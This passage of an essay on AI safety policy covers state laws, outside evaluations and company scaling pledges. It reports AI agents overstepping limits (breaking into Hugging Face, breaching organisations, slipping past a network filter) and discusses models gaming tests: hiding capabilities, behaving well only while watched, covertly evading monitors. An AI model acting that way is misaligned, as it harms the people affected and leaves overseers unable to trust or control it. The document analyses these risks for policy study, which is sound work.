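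Supporters of SB 53 may find one part of the suit more encouraging. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a law that forces companies to publish specific promises gives prosecutors more to check them against. How much this helps depends on how firmly the state applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by thirteen authors including Marta Ziosi, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Three of the thirteen also worked on the expert report that preceded the law.

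### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, especially while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed much the same sequence as California, but with a single bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

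KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) says that the RAISE Act's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, built on SB 53. That description fits the act's final text better than its original text, which New York's legislature approved three months before California's passed SB 53. Both legislatures were willing to forbid unreasonably dangerous releases, but neither governor was. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet compare how the two states enforce their laws. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires outside safety auditors, which SB 1047 would have required in California from that January.

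## Outside evaluation: evidence that both sides want and read differently

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and either the developer or outsiders can run it. Outside evaluation looks like the ideal shared demand for people who disagree about how hard alignment is, for much the same reason transparency did. Someone who thinks alignment is easy expects the models to pass, and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible expects a serious test to reveal something frightening while there is still time to act.

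Bills for outside evaluation passed votes by wide margins in 2026. Illinois passed a bill requiring audits of frontier developers by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to a software vendor's commentary, Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). California's Assembly voted 67 to 6 for a voluntary scheme, a much wider margin than SB 1047 won there (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

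These measures give outsiders very different amounts of access. Some evaluators get a few weeks with a finished model, while others work inside the company as it trains the next one.

### Government testing before release

The least intrusive kind of evaluation is a voluntary test by a government institute. OpenAI has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the session and impersonate the user on other websites.

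People with very different views of alignment can interpret a result like this the same way, because the attack either works or it doesn't, and engineers can fix the flaw. They can also broadly agree on what it means when a test shows that a model can or can't help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It is much harder for them to agree on how to interpret tests of what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

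In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Because the scheme is voluntary, it gives the government no obvious way to stop a company that dislikes the result from releasing its model.

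Safety advocates objected to the scheme's secrecy. In September a group of organisations praised the administration's efforts but asked Trump to publish the testing framework and make the process public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This matters for a coalition because a clean result from an unpublished test can reassure only people who already trust both the government and the company.

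### Compulsory audits in Illinois and voluntary ones in California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds an audit requirement to transparency rules like those in California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, found no equivalent duty in California or New York law. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

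The developer picks and pays its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If an audit exposes a violation, only the state's attorney general can act on it, with a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer did its own testing from assessments that apply independent methods. An annual compliance audit seems closer to the first kind. It would show whether the company had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were enough to contain a misaligned model. The federal draft of June 2026 would have had auditors also judge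 whether the promises were adequate.

California took almost the opposite approach. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, under the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate press release that it put into law a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel, whose report had shaped SB 53. The same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

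The sanctions in AB 1405 apply to auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, auditors may not stop their employees from reporting wrongdoing or punish them for it, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Under SB 813, an AI company that expects a bad assessment can choose not to request one.

SB 813, sponsored by an organisation called Fathom, had been more ambitious. The version that the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) analysed in January would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Two senators voted against the bill in the appropriations committee. In a version described by the California State Assembly, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and higher standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum. The title of the final act mentions only the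 verification organisations.

Illinois requires the largest developers to be audited but lets them hire the auditor, while California supervises auditors but does not require anyone to use them. A law that did both would be much stronger, but it would probably be harder to pass by 110 votes to none.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. A committee of independent board members would receive the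 reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. It also left open who should pay, which CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed among the questions still unresolved in October. After a bad result, everyone responsible for fixing the problem works for the company or sits on its board.

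Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to CNBC, critics compared self-policing by AI companies to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The self-policing that worries these critics probably also explains how Trump, who had rejected guardrails on AI, and six competing companies could sign one document. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

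### Evaluators inside the companies

The most intrusive proposal is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access and can watch training as it happens. Dario Amodei promised this for Anthropic in a 12 September essay about slowing AI development, and Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic then chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic was also discussing a role for Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests frontier models and would use its own funding.

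Both choices drew objections. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Sacks was among the critics who thought METR was too close to Anthropic's staff and investors to be independent. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

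People who fear lenient tests distrust an evaluator that earns money from the industry, while people who think the danger is exaggerated distrust one whose friends and funders worry about that danger. A coalition that wants both groups to believe the results may need two evaluators, or one that both groups helped choose.

The companies and evaluators also had to agree on who controls publication. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose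 major redactions. This is hard to resolve even if everyone is honest, because details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

OpenAI's terms became clearer on 16 November, when it reached agreements with four groups. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would notice.
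- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule is sensible because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

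The evaluators' access still falls well short of an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that evaluation teams often need OpenAI's approval for their members, and that OpenAI can choose which staff they talk to. METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

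ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he suspected OpenAI was retreating from it. If he is right, this is a small example of a modest measure displacing a more demanding one. He still thought the four groups were good choices and was glad the work was happening at all.

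Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

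Even generous access may not be enough for outsiders to understand an incident. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face hack. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

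### Why a clean result reassures only some people

Suppose an evaluator has full access, publishes everything and finds nothing wrong. People's reactions would still depend on what they believed beforehand.

An invented example shows why. Call a model dangerous if it would work against its developers when it got the chance. Safe models pass a certain test 98% of the time, and dangerous ones pass it 80% of the time, because most of them behave well while someone is testing them. If *p* is a person's estimate before the test that the model is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives their estimate after a pass as

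0.8 × *p* / (0.8 × *p* + 0.98 × (1 − *p*)).

Someone who starts at 1% gets 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.9702), or about 0.8%. Someone who starts at 90% gets 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.098), or about 88%. The same calculation for a failure uses the failure rates, which are 20% for dangerous models and 2% for safe ones.

| View | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.8% | 9% |
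| Moderate | 20% | 17% | 71% |
| Near-impossible | 90% | 88% | 99% |

A test like this is more useful to a coalition for warning of danger than for settling disagreements. A pass hardly changes anyone's estimate. The person at 0.8% takes it as confirmation and wants to release the model, while the person at 88% still thinks that would be reckless. A failure is much more informative, because dangerous models fail ten times as often as safe ones. It changes the moderate's estimate the most, from 20% to 71%.

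The example assumes that both sides agree on how good the test is, but they may not. Someone who thinks alignment is easy may believe that only 20% of dangerous models would pass, so a clean result would cut their estimate from 1% to 0.2%. Someone who starts at 90% and thinks a dangerous model would pass as often as a safe one should stay at 90%. Much of the dispute about evaluations is about how often a dangerous model would pass.

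More tests would help if each gave independent evidence. With the original numbers, it would take eleven passes in a row to bring the pessimist from 90% to below 50%. But an unsafe model that passes one test will probably pass similar ones, so eleven passes might give little more evidence than one. Developers now take seriously the possibility that models recognise tests and change their behaviour. OpenAI tells researchers to track this in its September guidelines, according to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

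Evaluators also face problems unrelated to deception. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations other than the ones tested. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said in the same report that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that groups of AI agents are harder still. "It's a mess," she said. So even someone who rejects all claims that AI systems scheme has reason to be cautious when a model passes its tests.

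Even a test that no dangerous model could pass would show only that the current model was safe, not that alignment is easy. MIRI's claim is about systems more capable than their supervisors, so a pessimist could accept the result without changing their forecast for the model's successors.

### Making results count for both sides

Medical researchers register their predictions before a trial so that they cannot reinterpret the outcome afterwards. People who disagree about alignment could do the same with an evaluation. For example, before METR examines OpenAI's largest training run, each side could write down how often it expects METR to find a model evading its monitors, and what result would change its mind.

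If both sides expect the same result, the test may still be useful to engineers, but it will do little to settle the disagreement, and the money might be better spent on a test for which their predictions differ. If someone says that no result could change their mind, that is also useful for the coalition to know. The method works less well for claims about superintelligence, because someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible can still predict a long series of clean results before a failure.

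A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and it puts the burden of persuasion on the company developing the system. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to publish such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, went further in one respect by stating that companies should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

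The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains a model to be aligned, confines it and monitors it. They require someone outside the team that wrote the case to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing the affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

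This is closer to what a pessimist would want than a pass mark on a test, because the run should continue only if there is a convincing argument. A lack of bad evidence is no longer enough. Everyone with a veto currently works for OpenAI, and the dissenting report would be more convincing to outsiders if it were written by someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible.

Apollo's assessment shows how outsiders could test such an argument one claim at a time. Its team will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim could matter most to the dispute. If evaluators could show that a model's reasoning would reveal subversion, a dangerous model would pass much less often than 80% of the time, and a pass would be stronger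 evidence of safety. In the invented example, the pass rate for dangerous models would have to fall to about 11% before a single pass could lower someone's estimate from 90% to 50%.

By December OpenAI wanted rival companies to accept a similar burden of proof. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal left open where the first threshold would be and what a company would have to show to pass it, and people who start at 1% and 90% are unlikely to agree on either.

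## Company promises to stop if danger signs appear

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a costly step, such as stopping, if a stated sign of danger appears. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can all accept the same promise because they differ only on whether the sign will appear. Someone who thinks alignment is easy expects the company will never have to stop, while someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible expects it will have to stop soon.

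METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that frontier developers make such promises. A company would state which capabilities its safeguards could not yet handle, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model developed them before the safeguards improved. For example, if a model could help someone build a bioweapon and the company could not protect it from theft, the company would stop developing models of that kind until its security improved. METR, then called ARC Evals, made the proposal partly because it hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, development would continue unless dangerous capabilities appeared.

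METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. A month after publication, it added that it did not mean them to replace regulation. Some readers had worried that METR would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation and with METR's advice. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication.

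Each level required stricter security and tighter limits on use. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not meet the requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

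Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. Staff would test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. The tests would trigger with a sixfold margin before the level that worried staff. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write a new test and resume training. Otherwise, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place.

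The policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR had suggested a broader exception, under which a company could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

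### How good the warning sign has to be

In the invented example used earlier to test support for a halt, the halt costs 30 units and removes 60% of the chance of losing 100. If catastrophe would otherwise happen, the halt is worth 60 − 30 = 30 units. If it would not, the halt simply loses 30. A halt that starts only after a warning sign depends on two more numbers. Let *d* be the chance that the sign appears in a dangerous world and *f* the chance of a false alarm in a safe one. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe, the promise is worth

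30 × *p* × *d* − 30 × (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose the sign appears in 80% of dangerous worlds. Someone with the easy view, who puts *p* at 1%, gains 30 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.24 units from the promise. They lose 29.7 × *f* units to false alarms, so the promise is worth supporting only if *f* is below about 0.8%. The moderate, who puts *p* at 20%, can support it as long as *f* is below 20%.

Someone with the near-impossible view, at 90%, would support the promise even if a false alarm were certain, but has to worry about missed warnings. With no false alarms, the promise is worth 21.6 units to this person if *d* is 80%, but only 2.7 if *d* is 10%. An unconditional halt is worth 24, so the promise is better only if the sign appears in more than about 89% of dangerous worlds.

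Making a test more sensitive usually raises both *d* and *f*. The table compares a sensitive trigger with one that goes off only when the evidence is overwhelming.

| View | Sensitive trigger (*d* = 80%, *f* = 10%) | Late trigger (*d* = 30%, *f* = 0.2%) | Unconditional halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2.7 | +0.03 | −29.4 |
| Moderate | +2.4 | +1.8 | −18 |
| Near-impossible | +21.3 | +8.1 | +24 |

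Adding either trigger to the promise can win over the moderate, who opposes an unconditional halt. To also keep the person who thinks alignment is easy, the coalition has to use the late trigger, which is worth well under half as much to the pessimist as the sensitive one.

The argument therefore shifts from how likely catastrophe is to how well the trigger works. This is progress, because researchers can study a test more easily than the chance of extinction. But, as with other evaluations, people's views of alignment affect how far they trust the test. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a misaligned model at level 4 might be aware enough to hide its capabilities during some tests. METR also worried about constant false alarms, and did not assume that anyone could build tests that caught the early signs without them.

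The formula also assumes that the company stops in time and keeps its promise. If there is only a 10% chance that it will, every value in the two trigger columns falls to a tenth of its size. Nobody changes sides, but the sensitive trigger is then worth about 2.1 units to the pessimist, who should reject the promise if it lowers the chance of an unconditional halt by more than about 9 percentage points.

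### Sixteen companies promise the same in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a similar promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Anthropic, China's Zhipu.ai and France's Mistral AI among them. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he welcomed the commitment to halt models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

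Meta signed, although none of its executives had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. A company that doubts the danger gives up little by making such a promise, because it expects never to reach the threshold. Companies were to take advice from trusted actors, including their governments where appropriate, but they could define their own thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or other factors. They could also change their approach later if they explained why in public. The signatories therefore never had to agree on *d* or *f*, which made it easy for them to sign but also made the promise hard to enforce.

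### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that pledge. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

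Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It also promises to report publicly on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

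The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

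Anthropic gave biology as an example of an ambiguous threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

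In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described another problem. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted its staff to be able to report a high risk without triggering a pause or slowdown.

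### What critics of the change said

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, were alarmed at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge meant that doing so would damage its reputation more. They say a pause would also have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. A report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but justifies the release would not get the same reaction.

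Karnofsky had already addressed the argument about signals in his post on the day of the change. He argued that a pause sends a useful signal only if others can see the danger. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would seem to be crying wolf, and its rivals would benefit. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance because he has very little confidence that he could specify those circumstances.

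Another criticism from Williams and Freund is harder to answer. If stopping alone would harm any company too much, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation that would stop everyone. A reader of Karnofsky's post went further, accusing him of shirking responsibility on government regulation and saying Amodei had done the same for some time. Nine months later Amodei was asking Congress to give the government power to halt development, so the criticism was somewhat weaker by the end of the year.

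Critics also said that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was. In October 2024 Anthropic had widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He mainly wanted companies to feel pressure to finish their safeguards, which would work even if nobody expected them to stop. Some supporters had therefore welcomed a promise to stop that one of its designers valued mostly for other reasons.

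Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new version. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They liked the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

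### Competition, vague thresholds or disagreement about alignment

Disagreement about how hard alignment is seems to have played little part in breaking the promise. Anthropic did not say that alignment had turned out to be easier than it feared, and Karnofsky describes the size of the risk from misaligned superintelligence as very uncertain. The requirement he considered out of reach was largely about preventing theft of the models. At the higher levels, Anthropic would have had to protect them from state-backed attackers, and he thought it could do that within about two years only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect was similar. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could want that protection as much as someone who thinks it is hard.

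Vague thresholds mattered, but Anthropic could work with one when the required response was manageable. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it could not show that they would. It introduced the level 3 safeguards anyway, at a cost it called reasonable. It faced similar uncertainty about higher levels, where compliance might mean stopping for years, and it rewrote the policy before any model reached them.

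That contrast makes competition the most convincing explanation. In the invented example, the gain of 30 units in a dangerous world assumes that everyone stops. If one company stops and the others continue, the halt might remove 6% of the risk instead of 60%. Suppose it also subtracts 10 units because the careful company loses its influence and much of its safety research. Even if the warning is correct, the result is 6 − 10 = −4 units. The halt is then a mistake on every view of alignment, and a better test would not help.

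Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Vague thresholds produced ambiguous results that could not persuade them, which made competitive pressure harder to overcome. These are Anthropic's own explanations of its decision, though, and it had a commercial interest in continuing, regardless of what its rivals did.

### The pauses companies made in 2026

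Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. Several paused parts of their work later that year, but mostly for other reasons.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

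In September OpenAI stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. News agencies linked this to different incidents. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, described an agent that had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

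The closest thing to a written trigger was OpenAI's safety framework. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's "critical" level. It also reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. Crossing the threshold seems to have led to stronger safeguards and a partial pause, but it did not keep the model off the market.

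Anthropic's delay of 30 November was different again because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic had raised the standard of safety and security it required before training, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. This resembles the 2023 policy, which required safeguards to be ready before training went ahead, but Anthropic was applying a standard it had just raised, not responding to a warning sign it had promised to act on.

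The delay also tests the argument that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay could be longer, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for only two weeks, rose more than 10% that day, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before. A careful company can evidently survive a delay of weeks, but this is little evidence of whether it could survive the pause of several years that worried Karnofsky.

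Like transparency laws, pauses that follow incidents offer little to someone who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to recover. Because the companies had no written condition for stopping, they also had no agreed condition for starting again, and each decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic adopted one rule that applies even without a warning sign. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more advanced one. Nobody has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, so ambiguous test results can't undermine the rule. But the wait applies equally to safe and dangerous models, so it has to be short enough that people who expect no danger will accept it.

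### Red lines set by governments

Governments could deal with the competition problem by setting red lines themselves, meaning levels of danger, defined in advance, that no developer may cross. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would include the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

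If such a line applied to every developer, the first company to reach it would not lose its place to a rival that ignored it. In the invented example, this restores the gain of 30 units in a dangerous world. A regulator would also have less reason than the company to decide that a model had fallen just short of the line. An agreement among developers could achieve some of this. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, examines how developers could pause together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Each would still have to trust that the others had stopped.

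Anthropic's results on biological weapons would be just as ambiguous to a government official, however, so a workable rule also has to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would require the developer to argue convincingly that the risk was contained, which Karnofsky compares to US drug regulation. Such a rule acts like the sensitive trigger in the table. It catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones, so pessimists and moderates may support it while people who think alignment is easy oppose it.

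A line that requires proof of danger is closer to the late trigger and could keep all three in the coalition. But with tests as uncertain as those of 2026, it might not stop anything until a model had already caused serious harm. Amodei's November proposal would have regulators judge whether each model's risk was acceptable. Regulators would not need to define every danger in advance, but people who disagree about alignment would repeat the same argument over each new model.

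## The campaign to say plainly that superintelligence would kill everyone

People who disagree about whether danger signs will appear can still agree to stop AI development if they do. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks alignment is nearly impossible, decided to stop seeking such agreements and leave compromise to others. It chose instead to tell politicians and the public that superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments shut down frontier AI development. Other safety advocates have since argued about whether this helps or hurts them.

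### Why MIRI chose bluntness

MIRI used to concentrate on technical alignment research, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time.

MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy on 29 May that aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that this would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. It thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that the systems in question would kill everyone, including their own children.

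Several people advised Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, to be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public. Second, she thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. Third, she thought MIRI's demands were so large that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to meet them. She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

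MIRI's strategy also included a milder request, that governments and labs prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to. A moderate could support this without accepting MIRI's other beliefs.

In the invented example used to test support for a halt, a pessimist should give up the transparency rule if that raises the chance of a halt by more than about 1.5 percentage points. This helps explain why MIRI chose blunt messaging, which could be worthwhile on its estimates even if it ruined the rule. Moderates, who might have been MIRI's allies, would then lose the rule they want and face a greater chance of the halt they oppose.

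### The book

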